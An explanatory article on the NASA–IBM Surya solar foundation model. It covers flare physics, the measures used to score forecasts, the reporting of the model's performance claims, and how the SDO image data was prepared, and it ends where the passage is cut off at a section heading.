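# Surya, the NASA and IBM AI model for forecasting solar flares

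## What solar flares are, and how forecasts of them are scored

Surya is an AI model for forecasting activity on the Sun, released by NASA and IBM in August 2025. It was trained on satellite images, and its most prominent use is to estimate whether a strong solar flare will occur in the next 24 hours. A solar flare is a sudden burst of radiation from a small part of the Sun's atmosphere. Flares can black out long-distance radio on the daylit side of the Earth, and the strongest ones usually come with eruptions that can disturb satellites and power grids. Space weather services had been forecasting flares for decades before Surya, so there were already established methods for making forecasts and scoring them.

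### How magnetic energy builds up and escapes

Most flares start in active regions, patches of strong, tangled magnetic field that often show up as groups of dark sunspots. Magnetic field lines leave the surface in one part of an active region, arch through the corona (the Sun's thin, hot outer atmosphere) and return to the surface in another. By convention, the polarity is positive where the field points outward and negative where it points inward.

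For any pattern of field at the surface, one arrangement of the field above it holds the least energy. Physicists call this the potential field. Churning gas inside the Sun drags the roots of the field lines about, which stretches and twists the arches away from that lowest state. The surplus is free energy, and it is the only part a flare can draw on. Toriumi (2024), in *Solar Sources of Flares and CMEs*, writes it as

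ΔE = ∫ (B² / 8π) dV − ∫ (B_pot² / 8π) dV

where B is the strength of the actual field, B_pot is the strength of the potential field, and the integrals add up the energy over the volume of the corona.

A flare releases stored magnetic energy when strained field lines break and rejoin in a simpler pattern, a process called magnetic reconnection. NASA's *Solar Flares FAQs* (2022) compare it to a twisted rubber band letting go. The energy heats gas to more than a million degrees, accelerates particles and may throw part of the corona into space. According to Toriumi, a flare releases 10²⁹ to 10³² ergs over tens of minutes to hours. The upper end is comparable to the energy of a billion hydrogen bombs. One flare uses only a fraction of the region's stored energy, so a region that has just flared may well flare again.

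Strong flares tend to start along a polarity inversion line, the boundary between a positive patch of field and a negative one. In a relaxed region, the arches cross this line roughly at right angles. When the two patches slide past each other, they drag the arches round until the field runs almost along the line, and the line is called "sheared". Toriumi gives typical figures for the regions that flare most: a shear of 80 to 90 degrees, a horizontal field above 4,000 gauss (the Earth's field at the ground is about half a gauss), and a vertical field that changes by about 100 gauss for every thousand kilometres across the line. *Numerical Simulations of Flare-productive Active Regions* (Toriumi, 2017) modelled four kinds of active region and found that free energy collects in a sheet of electric current above the line, and that certain measurements of the surface field reflect the stored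 energy with high accuracy. The second finding helps explain why forecasting from surface maps works, which is useful because telescopes map the surface field routinely, while the field in the corona is much harder to measure.

Active region 13842 went through the whole sequence within a few days in the autumn of 2024. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Magnetic Evolution of Highly-Sheared Region in Active Region 13842*, followed a small positive spot as it drifted north along the edge of the region's main negative sunspot. New negative patches surfaced on the far side of the sunspot, ran into it and pushed it towards the small spot. New positive patches also ran into the small spot from behind and sped it up. Hou and colleagues computed the magnetic field in the corona from the surface maps. At noon on 30 September they found sheared arches with no twisted structure. Late on 1 October, just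 before a very strong flare, a rope of field lines twisted by up to about 2 turns lay above the inversion line. A new, tighter rope of about 2.7 turns then formed, and 38 hours after the first flare the region produced the largest flare of the current solar cycle up to the time of their paper.

Hou and colleagues also noticed that the most strained strip of the surface magnetic field shrank and lost energy gradually before the large flares, and they suggest that such a decline could be a precursor. But they studied only one region, which they picked because it flared. A forecaster would need to know how often regions that don't flare show the same decline.

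According to Toriumi's review, the regions that produce flares tend to be large, magnetically complex and fast-changing. A large region can hold more energy, a complex one has more of it available as free energy, and a fast-changing one gains energy faster than it loses it. "Delta" sunspots, in which dark cores of both magnetic polarities sit inside a single grey surround, are particularly prone to flares. One delta region produced more than 200 flares and the magnetic storm that blacked out Quebec in March 1989.

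According to a 2022 NASA page, scientists cannot yet predict when a specific flare will occur and can only measure conditions that make one more likely. Weather forecasters use the laws of physics to calculate how the current atmosphere will change. *Advances and Challenges in Solar Flare Prediction* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says this approach is difficult for the Sun because it requires a lot of computing, the starting conditions in the corona are uncertain, and some structures are too small to resolve. Some physicists think of flares as avalanches, in which a small disturbance sets off a chain of reconnections that may stop early or continue. If they are right, some of the uncertainty might remain even with perfect maps of the Sun.

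### The A to X scale

Forecasters grade a flare by its peak brightness in soft X-rays, which the GOES satellites of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) measure at wavelengths of 0.1 to 0.8 nanometres. The classes, from weakest to strongest, are A, B, C, M and X. Each class starts at ten times the flux of the one before, and the number after the letter is a multiple of that starting value, so an M5 flare is five times as bright as an M1 and half as bright as an X1. Class X has no upper limit. "Strong flare" here means class M or X, a peak of at least 0.00001 watts per square metre.

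NOAA's five-step scale for radio blackouts uses the same measurement. The figures below come from the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Solar Flares (Radio Blackouts)* and *NOAA Space Weather Scales*.

| Flare level | Peak flux (W/m²) | Effect on high-frequency radio, daylit side | Events per 11-year cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00000001 | Below the scale | – |
| B | 0.0000001 | Below the scale | – |
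| C | 0.000001 | Below the scale | – |
| M1 | 0.00001 | Weak or minor degradation | 2,000 |
| M5 | 0.00005 | Contact lost for tens of minutes | 350 |
| X1 | 0.0001 | Wide-area blackout for about an hour | 175 |
| X10 | 0.001 | Blackout over most of the daylit side, one to two hours | 8 |
| X20 | 0.002 | Complete blackout for a number of hours | Fewer than 1 |

The class of strong flares is therefore broad. Most of them are near the bottom of the class, where the practical effect is small, so a forecast of "M or above" mainly concerns those. Strong flares also cluster around solar maximum, the part of the solar cycle when sunspots are most numerous.

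### Flares, coronal mass ejections and particle storms

A flare is light, and the part that affects Earth is mostly outside the visible range. Its X-rays and extreme ultraviolet rays knock electrons loose in the lower part of the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. High-frequency radio waves normally travel long distances by bending back to Earth from the upper ionosphere. After a flare, the waves lose their energy to collisions in the denser lower ionosphere, and ships and aircraft that rely on them lose contact. The atmosphere absorbs most of the flare's radiation, so it does not directly harm people on the ground.

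A coronal mass ejection is a cloud of magnetised plasma, often weighing billions of tons, that travels far more slowly than the radiation from a flare. The fastest ones reach the Earth in 15 to 18 hours and slower ones take several days, according to NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Coronal Mass Ejections*. When the cloud arrives, it can set off a geomagnetic storm, a disturbance of the Earth's own magnetic field. These storms do more damage than the flare itself. They upset voltage control in power grids, can damage transformers, and interfere with the tracking and orientation of satellites.

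The third hazard is a solar radiation storm, a stream of fast charged particles, mainly protons. Eruptions and the shock waves ahead of them accelerate these particles. The fastest reach Earth about ten minutes after the event, while others take many hours. The particles damage satellite electronics, endanger astronauts, and in extreme cases expose people on high-altitude polar flights to radiation. They can also disrupt radio near the poles for days.

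Because a mass ejection travels much more slowly than light, forecasters can wait until a space telescope sees the cloud leave the Sun, estimate its speed and direction, and still give most of a day's warning. A flare's light reaches the Earth in about eight minutes, and *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods, I* (Barnes, Leka and colleagues, 2016) gives this short delay as the reason for forecasting flares before they happen. In practice, forecasters can't use even those eight minutes, because the first sign of a flare arrives together with the harmful radiation. Any warning has to be based on the state of the Sun before the flare begins.

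The three hazards often occur together. The strongest flares almost always accompany a mass ejection, so a flare forecast gives some early hint of the other dangers. But mass ejections can leave the Sun without a large flare, and a grid operator cannot tell from a flare forecast whether an ejection will hit the Earth.

### Forecasting before Surya

The oldest forecasting method relies on the appearance of sunspots. In 1939, as Shao and colleagues recount, the physicist Ronald Giovanelli showed that the chance of a flare rises with the area of a sunspot group and also depends on the group's type and how fast it grows. Forecasters later made this systematic with classification schemes. The McIntosh scheme sorts sunspot groups into 60 classes by size, shape and how tightly the spots are packed, and the Mount Wilson scheme sorts them by how mixed their magnetic polarities are. *Flare forecasting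 at the Met Office Space Weather Operations Centre* (2017) describes how forecasters at the UK's weather service issue a table of sunspot groups every six hours, with both classifications and the chances of M and X flares. In the US, NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center issues the official forecast every 12 hours, covering the next three days.

A class becomes a forecast through statistics. Bloomfield, Higgins and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking of Solar Flare Forecasting Methods*, counted how many flares each McIntosh class had produced per day in older records. If flares arrive at random at an average rate of μ per day, the chance of at least one in the next 24 hours is

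P = 1 − e^(−μ)

The estimated chance of a strong flare was 1% for the smallest and simplest sunspot groups, and 84% for one class of very large, densely packed groups that averaged 1.85 strong flares a day. The method doesn't model the physics of flares, and it treats every group in a class alike. Other forecasters used a region's own record of small flares to estimate its chance of a large one. Human forecasters at NOAA also issued their own probabilities alongside a look-up table of past rates.

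Machine learning replaces the fixed classes with patterns that a computer finds in past data. It was first used in flare forecasting in the 2000s, and from about 2015 it had much better data in the detailed magnetic maps from NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory. Bobra and Couvidat's *Solar Flare Prediction Using SDO/HMI Vector Magnetic Field Data* (2014) is the usual reference point. They described each active region by numbers computed from its magnetic map, and trained an algorithm to separate the regions that went on to flare from those that did not. Researchers still had to choose which numbers to compute. Later systems used neural networks that took as input either the maps themselves, as images, or a region's measurements over many hours.

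It is hard to say how much each step improved the forecasts. At a 2009 workshop, Barnes and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons, in which developers applied their methods to the same magnetic data from 2000 to 2005. No method clearly beat the others, and for strong flares none did substantially better than forecasting the average flare rate. The organisers supplied only one snapshot of each region per day, which disadvantaged methods that use a region's recent history. Still, several methods scored well below their developers' previously published scores.

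Surya belongs to a newer type, the foundation model, which is a large model trained once on a broad body of data, without aiming at any single task, and then adapted to many narrower tasks with a modest amount of extra training. The language models behind chatbots, for example, first learn to predict the next piece of text and are then adapted to translation or programming. Strong flares are an obvious candidate for this approach because few of the many available images of the Sun precede one. Shao and colleagues describe a public collection of 950,047 magnetic images of active regions, of which only 2,843, or 0.3%, are labelled as being followed by an X-class flare within a day. A foundation model can first learn from all the images, including the quiet ones, how the Sun normally looks and changes, though whether this helps with flares has to be tested.

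### How to score a forecast of something rare

Take 100 days, with a strong flare on 10 of them. A forecaster who says "no flare" every day is right on 90 days, an accuracy of 90%, without having looked at the Sun. Accuracy is close to useless for flares for this reason, and researchers score yes-or-no forecasts with measures built from four counts:

- true positives (TP), flares that the forecaster predicted;
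- false negatives (FN), flares that the forecaster missed;
- false positives (FP), alarms on quiet days;
- true negatives (TN), quiet days without an alarm.

The True Skill Statistic, or TSS, is the share of flare days that the forecaster caught minus the share of quiet days that drew a false alarm:

TSS = TP / (TP + FN) − FP / (FP + TN)

The TSS runs from −1 to 1. The forecaster who never predicts a flare catches 0 of the 10 flares and raises 0 false alarms on the 90 quiet days, so the TSS is 0. One who predicts a flare every day catches all 10 but also raises a false alarm on all 90 quiet days, so the TSS is 1 − 1, which is also 0.

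The Heidke Skill Score, or HSS, compares the number of correct calls with the number that luck would produce:

HSS = 2 (TP × TN − FN × FP) / [(TP + FN)(FN + TN) + (TP + FP)(FP + TN)]

Here too 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and both of these lazy forecasters score 0.

The F1 score leaves out the quiet days that the forecaster called correctly. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that proved right) and recall (the share of flares caught), which works out as

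F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A forecaster who always predicts "no flare" gets an F1 of 0, but one who always predicts "flare" gets 20 / 110, or 0.18, despite having no skill.

Now suppose another forecaster catches 7 of the 10 flares and raises false alarms on 18 of the 90 quiet days. This forecaster is right on 79 days, fewer than the 90 days someone would get right by never predicting a flare. The same forecasts get quite different scores on three valid measures. The TSS is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Placing the same 25 alarms at random would give 70 correct days on average. The forecaster improved on that by 9 days out of a possible 30, so the HSS is 0.30. The F1 score is 14 / 35, or 0.40.

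The scores also depend on the threshold at which a forecast probability becomes an alarm, so a published score is hard to interpret without it. Bloomfield and colleagues tried every threshold from 0 to 100% on forecasts of M-class flares between 1996 and 2010. With a threshold of 10%, their method caught 568 of 810 flaring cases and gave 3,832 false alarms, for a TSS of 0.52 and an HSS of 0.17. With a threshold of 40%, it caught 288 and gave 850 false alarms. The TSS fell to 0.32 and the HSS rose to 0.26, though the underlying probabilities were the same. In general, the TSS is highest when the threshold is close to the average flare rate, as *The NWRA Classification Infrastructure* (2018) notes. For rare flares, that is a few per cent. The HSS peaks at a higher threshold, where misses and false alarms are about equal.

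How common flares are in the test data matters as well. Suppose the forecaster above keeps exactly the same ability, catching 70% of flare cases and giving a false alarm in 20% of quiet ones, and only the mix of cases changes:

| Share of cases with a flare | TSS | HSS | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The 4% row is realistic for single active regions. In the records that Bloomfield and colleagues used, 858 of 22,276 daily observations of a region preceded a strong flare within a day. The share is much higher for the Sun as a whole, because any of several regions may flare. Researchers sometimes balance their data to 50% by discarding quiet cases, which makes the HSS and F1 far higher than they would be in daily use. Predicting a flare every time on such balanced data gives an F1 of 0.67.

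Bloomfield and colleagues proposed the TSS as the standard for comparing methods because it does not change with the ratio of flares to non-flares. However, it does not show what share of alarms are false, which is about seven in eight in the 4% row. Their own forecasts of X-class flares reached a TSS of 0.74 with an alarm threshold of 1%, but 97% of those alarms were false. *How to Train Your Flare Prediction Model* (2021) warns for this reason that a higher TSS does not necessarily mean a better forecast when flares are rare. How much false alarms matter depends on the user. An astronaut planning a spacewalk may accept many of them to avoid one missed flare, while an airline that reroutes flights at every alarm probably would not.

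TSS values from different studies are not always comparable. Barnes and colleagues point out that the score holds steady across test sets only if the flaring and quiet cases come from the same populations. Dropping regions that never flare removes the easiest quiet cases, so the score then measures performance on a different forecasting problem. Scores from small tests are also noisy. Bloomfield and colleagues calculated that in one study of 55 active regions, turning a single hit into a miss would lower the TSS for M-class flares by 0.06. Shao and colleagues list published TSS values from 0.46 to 0.91 for day-ahead forecasts of strong flares by methods that came before Surya, but caution that these methods can't be ranked directly because the studies used different data, regions and testing procedures.

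## Who built Surya and what they said it could do

Surya came out of a partnership between NASA and IBM that began in 2023 with Prithvi, a family of foundation models for studying the Earth. The first Prithvi model learned from satellite images of land. In September 2024, IBM (2024) announced another Prithvi model for weather and climate, developed with NASA and with help from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. NASA (2025) counts Surya as the third foundation model from Rahul Ramachandran's team at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama.

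The models belong to NASA's "5+1" strategy, a plan to build a foundation model for each of its five science divisions, plus one language model that connects them. Surya is the model for heliophysics, the study of the Sun and its influence on the solar system. In the 2026 slides *Surya FM a foundation model in heliophysics*, the project's lead scientist, Muñoz-Jaramillo, explains that most researchers in the field can't afford to train a large model on the full archive of solar images. Surya, he says, is an experiment to find out whether it is worth paying for that training once and letting everyone reuse the result.

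The project team held a kick-off meeting in Huntsville on 2 and 3 October 2024, where they discussed the model's design and which uses would help solar physicists most. The same month, Roy, Singh and colleagues set out the plan in *AI Foundation Model for Heliophysics* (2024). They expected a foundation model to help most with rare events such as large flares, because it would need fewer labelled examples. They also reported early trials. One model with 1.8 billion parameters had to fill in hidden patches of solar images, much as the first Prithvi model did with images of the Earth, but it did badly. Models that forecast the next image learned faster, and the team later chose forecasting as Surya's main training task.

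NASA and IBM released Surya on 20 August 2025, less than eleven months after the kick-off. Ramachandran said his team can now go from scientific requirements to a working model in under a year. But by October 2024 the team had already prepared a dataset and run those trials, so the whole project probably took longer than that.

### The people and the money

Ramachandran's group, IMPACT, led development and designed the model with IBM Research. Sujit Roy at IMPACT and Johannes Schmude at IBM were the lead engineers. Schmude said the engineers were new to solar physics and relied on the physicists to tell them which questions mattered.

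NASA Headquarters assembled those physicists, and Andrés Muñoz-Jaramillo of the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) in Boulder, Colorado, led them. SwRI (2025) puts the science team at 12 members and says they developed the measures of performance. They also worked on the tasks that Surya would be fine-tuned for:

- Jinsu Hong and Chetraj Pandey of Georgia State University worked on flare forecasts.
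- Spiridon Kasapis of Princeton University worked on active regions.
- Dinesha Hegde of the University of Alabama in Huntsville and Vishal Upendran of the SETI Institute worked on the solar wind, the stream of particles that flows constantly from the Sun.
- Shah Bahauddin of the University of Colorado Boulder worked on the Sun's extreme ultraviolet output.

Madhulika Guhathakurta, a heliophysicist at NASA Headquarters, was the program scientist. The main technical paper, *Surya* (Roy, Schmude and colleagues, 2025), has 33 authors, including Thorsten Kurth of the chipmaker NVIDIA and Ata Akbari Asanjan of the Universities Space Research Association, a non-profit. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI model Surya helps scientists predict solar storms with greater accuracy*, the association worked mainly on implementing the model.

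NASA's Office of the Chief Science Data Officer funded the project. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot provided much of the computing. The US National Science Foundation leads this programme, which gives researchers access to AI hardware, some of it from NVIDIA. The team also thanked NASA's supercomputing division in the acknowledgements of *Surya*.

The people who built Surya also chose the tests and the measures of success. This is normal for a new model, and the physicists knew which problems mattered in their field, but it means all the performance claims at launch came from the developers.

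### What they released

The team put the trained model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and the code on GitHub. IBM Research also added Surya to TerraTorch, its software library for fine-tuning models of this kind. The licence is Apache 2.0, according to PyPI's *Surya* page. It lets anyone use, change and sell the software, provided they keep the copyright and licence notices.

A user can download the model and run a test that forecasts the Sun two hours ahead for 7 January 2014 and plots the result. The package also has code and sample data for fine-tuning Surya on four tasks: forecasting flares, outlining active regions, forecasting the solar wind and estimating the Sun's ultraviolet spectrum. With 366 million parameters, Surya is about a sixth the size of the NASA and IBM weather model. Roy has said researchers can fine-tune it on consumer hardware.

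NASA and IBM released the model with SuryaBench, a public dataset with a set of test tasks. To help check the claims about Surya, outside groups can train a competing model on the same images and score it on the same tasks. One scientist from outside the team, Kathy Reeves, who studies the Sun at the Harvard–Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, welcomed the release. She told IBM that picking out features and events from the huge archive had been laborious, and that scientists could now automate it.

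### The two-hour claim

NASA (2025) announced Surya in the press release *NASA, IBM's 'Hot' New AI Model Unlocks Secrets of Sun* and credited it with the "ability to generate visual predictions of solar flares two hours into the future". A visual prediction is an image of what the Solar Dynamics Observatory (SDO), the satellite that supplied the training data, should record at a later time.

IBM Research said that scientists can currently tell an hour in advance whether an active region is likely to flare, and that Surya gave a two-hour lead in experiments. It didn't say which existing method gives the one-hour warning. The comparison is odd because NOAA's official flare forecasts cover the next three days. Those forecasts are probabilities, though, and an image that showed a particular flare two hours early would be new.

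IBM told Gizmodo, for *NASA and IBM Unveil AI That Helps Scientists Forecast Solar Storms*, that Surya can also pinpoint where on the Sun a flare should occur. Space.com's *Meet Surya* reported that researchers could now predict the location of a flare for the first time. The "first time" claim is wrong, at least at the scale of a sunspot group, because the UK's Met Office was already giving the chances of M and X flares for each group on the visible disc.

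A caption in NASA's press release makes a much narrower claim, that early results suggest Surya can predict how a flare will develop "by looking at its beginning phase". On that reading, the flare has already started when the forecast is made. The forecast might help estimate how the flare will unfold, but it can't warn anyone beforehand. The usefulness of the two-hour claim therefore depends on whether Surya's images show flares that have not yet begun.

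NASA's Science Data Portal also said that Surya "was able to reproduce" the geomagnetic storm of 17 March 2015. The evidence was a predicted image of the Sun for 15 March, which showed a brightening at about the time a coronal mass ejection left the Sun. But a geomagnetic storm happens at the Earth, and the predicted images show only the Sun, so at most Surya reproduced a sign of the eruption that caused the storm.

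### The 16% claim

The other headline figure was a 16% improvement, which NASA, IBM and the press used to describe different things. Besides the sources above, the table includes Leese (2025), in a NASA digest of data news; Engadget's *IBM and NASA made an open-source AI model for predicting solar weather*; and Live Science's *IBM and NASA create first-of-its-kind AI*.

| Source | How it described the 16% |
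|---|---|
| NASA, press release | "These initial results surpass existing benchmarks by 16%", directly after the sentence on two-hour visual predictions |
| NASA, Science Data Portal | Better than "state-of-the-art models by up to 16 percent" at predicting strong flares in the next 24 hours |
| IBM Research | "a 16% improvement in solar flare classification accuracy" |
| Engadget, citing IBM's Juan Bernabe-Moreno | 16% more accurate on whether there will be a flare in the next 24 hours |
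| Leese, for NASA | Predicts flares two hours ahead "with an accuracy 16% above the benchmark" |
| Gizmodo | Predicts a flare two hours ahead "with a 16% improvement in flare classification accuracy" |
| Space.com | "accurately forecasted the strength of solar flares up to 16% more frequently" |
| Live Science | "16% more effective than any other tool currently available" |

The Science Data Portal and Bernabe-Moreno, who directs IBM Research Europe, gave the most specific versions of the claim, and they agree. The 16% refers to the day-ahead flare test, in which a fine-tuned version of Surya predicts whether a strong flare will occur in the next 24 hours. It does not refer to the predicted images. The two results were easy to confuse because they appeared next to each other in NASA's press release, and Leese and Gizmodo then merged them into a single claim. Space.com's version is wrong in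 another way, because in this test Surya predicts only whether a flare will reach class M, not how strong it will be.

"Accuracy" is also a poor word for the result, because the project's results table uses the TSS. In that table, the improvement on the flare task is 22%, not 16%. Both figures are relative to the earlier score. If an older model had a TSS of 0.50, a 16% improvement would raise it to 0.58. With the same rate of false alarms, that would mean catching 8 more of every 100 flares, not 16 more.

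That table compares Surya with AlexNet, a general image-recognition network from 2012, so Live Science's claim that Surya beats every tool currently available is much too strong. To support that claim, Surya would have to outperform the official forecasts and the best specialised flare models on the same days.

### NASA's correction

NASA corrected its press release the day it came out. The release first said that the team had trained Surya on 14 years of SDO data and that the model beat existing benchmarks by 15%. NASA changed these figures to 9 years and 16% without giving a reason. The 14 years may have come from the full set of prepared data, which runs from May 2010 to the end of 2024, but the team used only the years 2011 to 2019 for training and its own tests.

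The difference affects how far to trust the model, because the years left out include the rise of the current solar cycle, Solar Cycle 25. At launch, Surya therefore had no training on the period in which people would use it. Schmude told Gizmodo that the team still planned to test the model on Cycle 25. In July 2026, NASA and IBM still gave the old figure of 14 years on their joint Hugging Face page.

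SwRI made a different mistake in its own announcement. It described magnetic maps of the Sun as a possible future input for Surya, but the *Surya* paper lists them among the model's inputs.

### What the team has said since

The developers' statements in 2026 are mostly about getting other scientists to use and test the model. They held a first workshop at SwRI in Boulder from 12 to 16 January, according to Université Paris-Saclay's events calendar. More than 100 scientists joined the talks and more than 30 took part in the practical sessions, where they worked on 13 applications. Some had little or no experience of training AI models.

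The tone at the workshop was more careful than at the launch. According to the summaries in SpaceML's *Workshop Overview Videos*, Guhathakurta asked participants to treat the model as an object of study and learn from its errors. Roy said that Surya outperforms traditional models "in certain cases", including flare forecasting. Muñoz-Jaramillo warned researchers to keep their test data strictly separate so they don't fool themselves about how well a model works.

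Muñoz-Jaramillo was both enthusiastic and cautious in the slides for a talk at a symposium hosted by UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research. He described Surya as "competitive" in every application tested so far, a weaker word than those in the press releases. He also labeled the main training task, predicting future images, "Highly experimental!" and headed several slides "A tantalizing, but brittle result".

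In July 2026 Muñoz-Jaramillo announced another workshop, for 14 to 18 September at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland. Neither that notice, *2nd Surya foundation model workshop* (2026), nor the slides mention a new version of Surya or a forecasting service that uses it. The slides list possible further uses, such as forecasting disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and reconstructing the corona's magnetic field in three dimensions. At the January workshop the team also presented a prototype website, HelioAI.org, where researchers can share models like Surya and records of the models' performance.

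## The solar images Surya was trained on

All of Surya's training images came from SDO, which NASA launched in February 2010 and which collects about 1.5 terabytes of data a day. *The Solar Dynamics Observatory in the Living With a Star Era* (Guhathakurta, 2026) explains that earlier spacecraft often recorded solar activity only once it had become obvious. SDO watches the whole visible face of the Sun almost without a break. Its archive therefore includes both the days when magnetic energy builds up before a flare and the far more numerous days when no strong flare follows, and a forecasting model needs examples of each.

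The raw archive has to be processed before training because SDO's two imaging instruments have different pixel sizes and take pictures at different rates, and one of them is slowly losing sensitivity. *SuryaBench* (Roy, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team corrected for these problems when preparing the dataset of the same name.

### The 13 channels

For each moment, the dataset has 13 images, called channels, of the full solar disc. Eight come from the Atmospheric Imaging Assembly (AIA), which photographs the Sun's atmosphere in ultraviolet light. The other five come from the Helioseismic and Magnetic Imager (HMI), which maps the magnetic field and motion at the Sun's surface.

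The wavelengths that hot gas gives off depend on its temperature, so each AIA filter picks out gas in a particular temperature range. The temperatures below come from *A Machine Learning Dataset Prepared From the NASA Solar Dynamics Observatory Mission* (Galvez, Fouhey and colleagues, 2019), which lists them for emission lines at or near each wavelength. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre.

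| Channel | What it records | What it mainly shows |
|---|---|---|
| AIA 94 Å | Iron at 6.5 million degrees | Flares and other very hot gas |
| AIA 131 Å | Iron at 0.4 and 9.3 million degrees | Cool parts of the corona, and flares |
| AIA 171 Å | Iron at 0.6 million degrees | Arches of gas in the quiet corona |
| AIA 193 Å | Iron at 1.4 million degrees | The corona in general |
| AIA 211 Å | Iron at 1.9 million degrees | The corona above active regions |
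| AIA 335 Å | Iron at 2.7 million degrees | Hotter gas in active regions |
| AIA 304 Å | Much cooler helium | Layers just below the corona |
| AIA 1600 Å | Longer-wave ultraviolet light | The lowest part of the atmosphere |
| HMI line-of-sight field | Magnetic field towards or away from the viewer | Positive and negative patches |
| HMI field, three channels | The x, y and z components of the field | The field's direction, including shear |
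| HMI velocity | Gas motion towards or away from the viewer | Rotation and surface flows |

A single channel can be ambiguous. For example, a bright patch at 131 Å may be fairly cool gas or a flare, and the 94 Å image helps to tell which. The two instruments also complement each other, since HMI shows the roots of the magnetic arches at the surface and AIA shows the hot gas along them higher up.

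The line-of-sight map partly duplicates the three component maps but is much less noisy. Its noise is about 7 gauss, compared with about 70 gauss for the components, according to *ARENA*, by Bauer, Asensio Ramos and colleagues (2026), who built their own flare model from these images.

Each image is 4096 by 4096 pixels, the full resolution of SDO's cameras. The dataset that Galvez and colleagues released in 2019 has images of 512 by 512, with 1/64 as many pixels. Roy and colleagues report in the *Surya* paper that two groups that trained large solar models in 2024 also used images of that size. A pixel at the centre of the disc covers about 440 kilometres in SuryaBench and about 3,500 kilometres in the older dataset. In the regions that flare most, the magnetic field typically changes by about 100 gauss per thousand kilometres, so it would change by about 350 gauss across one of the older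 pixels. If that pixel straddles a polarity inversion line, the positive and negative fields within it partly cancel out. The drawback of full resolution is the amount of data, since a single set of 13 images contains 218 million numbers.

### Preparing the images

The team used a 12-minute interval for the whole dataset because HMI produces its low-noise magnetic maps that often. Most AIA channels take a picture every 12 seconds, so SuryaBench keeps about one in 60. For each magnetic map, the team looked for AIA images from the same moment and checked their quality flags. A flag other than zero indicates a problem, such as a satellite pointing the wrong way, a camera out of focus or missing data. If any AIA channel had a bad flag, the team looked for a time within two minutes when the images were good. If there was none, they left the original time out of the dataset.

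The team then aligned the images. In the raw files, the Sun is slightly off-centre and its north pole doesn't point straight up. In an example from January 2012, the magnetic map is upside down compared with the AIA image. The team updated the record of where the telescope was pointing, rotated each image to put north at the top, and centred the Sun. They also rescaled every image to 0.6 arcseconds per pixel (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

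AIA's pixels are already close to that size, but HMI's are 0.5 arcseconds wide, so its maps need new pixels that fall between the old ones. Each new value is a weighted average of the four nearest old values:

f = (1 − t)(1 − u) f₀₀ + t(1 − u) f₁₀ + (1 − t)u f₀₁ + tu f₁₁

Here f₀₀ and f₁₀ are the values at the bottom left and bottom right, f₀₁ and f₁₁ are those at the top left and top right, and t and u give the new point's position across and up, from 0 to 1. A point exactly in the middle gets a quarter of each value. This averaging slightly blurs the magnetic maps.

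The Sun also looks a little bigger in January than in July because Earth's orbit is not a perfect circle. The team resized every image so that the Sun's radius is 976 arcseconds, which makes the disc about 3,250 pixels wide. Without this step, a model could treat the yearly change in viewing distance as a change in the Sun.

Exposure time matters most for flares. AIA's exposures range from 0.05 to 2.9 seconds, and the camera automatically shortens them when part of the Sun becomes very bright. In the raw data, a flare can make the rest of the Sun look suddenly darker. A model could learn to recognise flares from this false dimming. Adjusting the brightness for exposure time removes it.

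AIA's sensors have also become less sensitive over the years, so the Sun would appear to fade in uncorrected images. The SuryaBench team multiplied the images by correction factors that the AIA team publishes. *SuryaBench* compares average brightness before and after this step, and only the corrected images show that Solar Cycle 25 is more active than Cycle 24.

The factors come from comparisons with SDO's third instrument, EVE, which measures the strength of the Sun's extreme ultraviolet light. According to *Multi-Channel Auto-Calibration for the Atmospheric Imaging Assembly using Machine Learning* (2020), scientists keep EVE accurate by occasionally launching instruments on rockets. But Galvez and colleagues note that the part of EVE that covered these wavelengths failed in May 2014. The corrections for later years are therefore probably less certain.

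The correction can push a bright pixel above 16,383, the highest value AIA can record, so the team capped pixels there. Flares produce the brightest pixels, so the cap may hide some of the difference between a strong flare and a very strong one.

### Scaling the numbers

Most pixels show the quiet Sun, and a few show extremely bright or strongly magnetic regions. If a model received these numbers unchanged, the few extreme values would dominate its training. A logarithm is the usual remedy because it squeezes large values together. Magnetic maps have negative values as well, so the formula applies the logarithm to the size of the number and then restores the sign:

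sign(x) · log(1 + |x|)

This version has a drawback for magnetic maps because it stretches out the weakest fields, where the readings are mostly noise. Roy and colleagues take the noise in the line-of-sight map to be 15 gauss, about twice Bauer and colleagues' figure. HMI records fields of up to about 4,500 gauss. With natural logarithms, log(16) is 2.77 and log(4,501) is 8.41, so fields of 15 gauss or less take up about a third of the scale.

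The Surya team solved this by dividing by 100 first:

sign(x) · log(1 + |x| / 100)

Now 15 gauss becomes log(1.15), or 0.14, and 4,500 gauss becomes log(46), or 3.83, so the noise takes up only about 4% of the scale. The table shows where different field strengths fall on the scale with each method.

| Field strength | Unchanged | Plain logarithm | Scaled logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 gauss | 0.3% | 33% | 4% |
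| 100 gauss | 2% | 55% | 18% |
| 1,000 gauss | 22% | 82% | 63% |
| 4,500 gauss | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The scaled version also gives fields above 1,000 gauss, which are common in the regions that produce strong flares, twice as much of the scale as a plain logarithm does. It works less well for the three component maps. If their noise is 70 gauss, as Bauer and colleagues say, that noise takes up 14% of the scale, compared with half under a plain logarithm.

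Bauer and colleagues used a linear scale for magnetic maps instead of a logarithm, and capped values at 300 gauss in either direction. This is simpler, but it makes a field of 400 gauss look the same as one of 4,000.

Finally, the Surya team subtracted each channel's average and divided by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. This puts all 13 channels on a similar scale, even though some are in gauss and others in units of brightness or speed.

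### Leakage and the Sun's rotation

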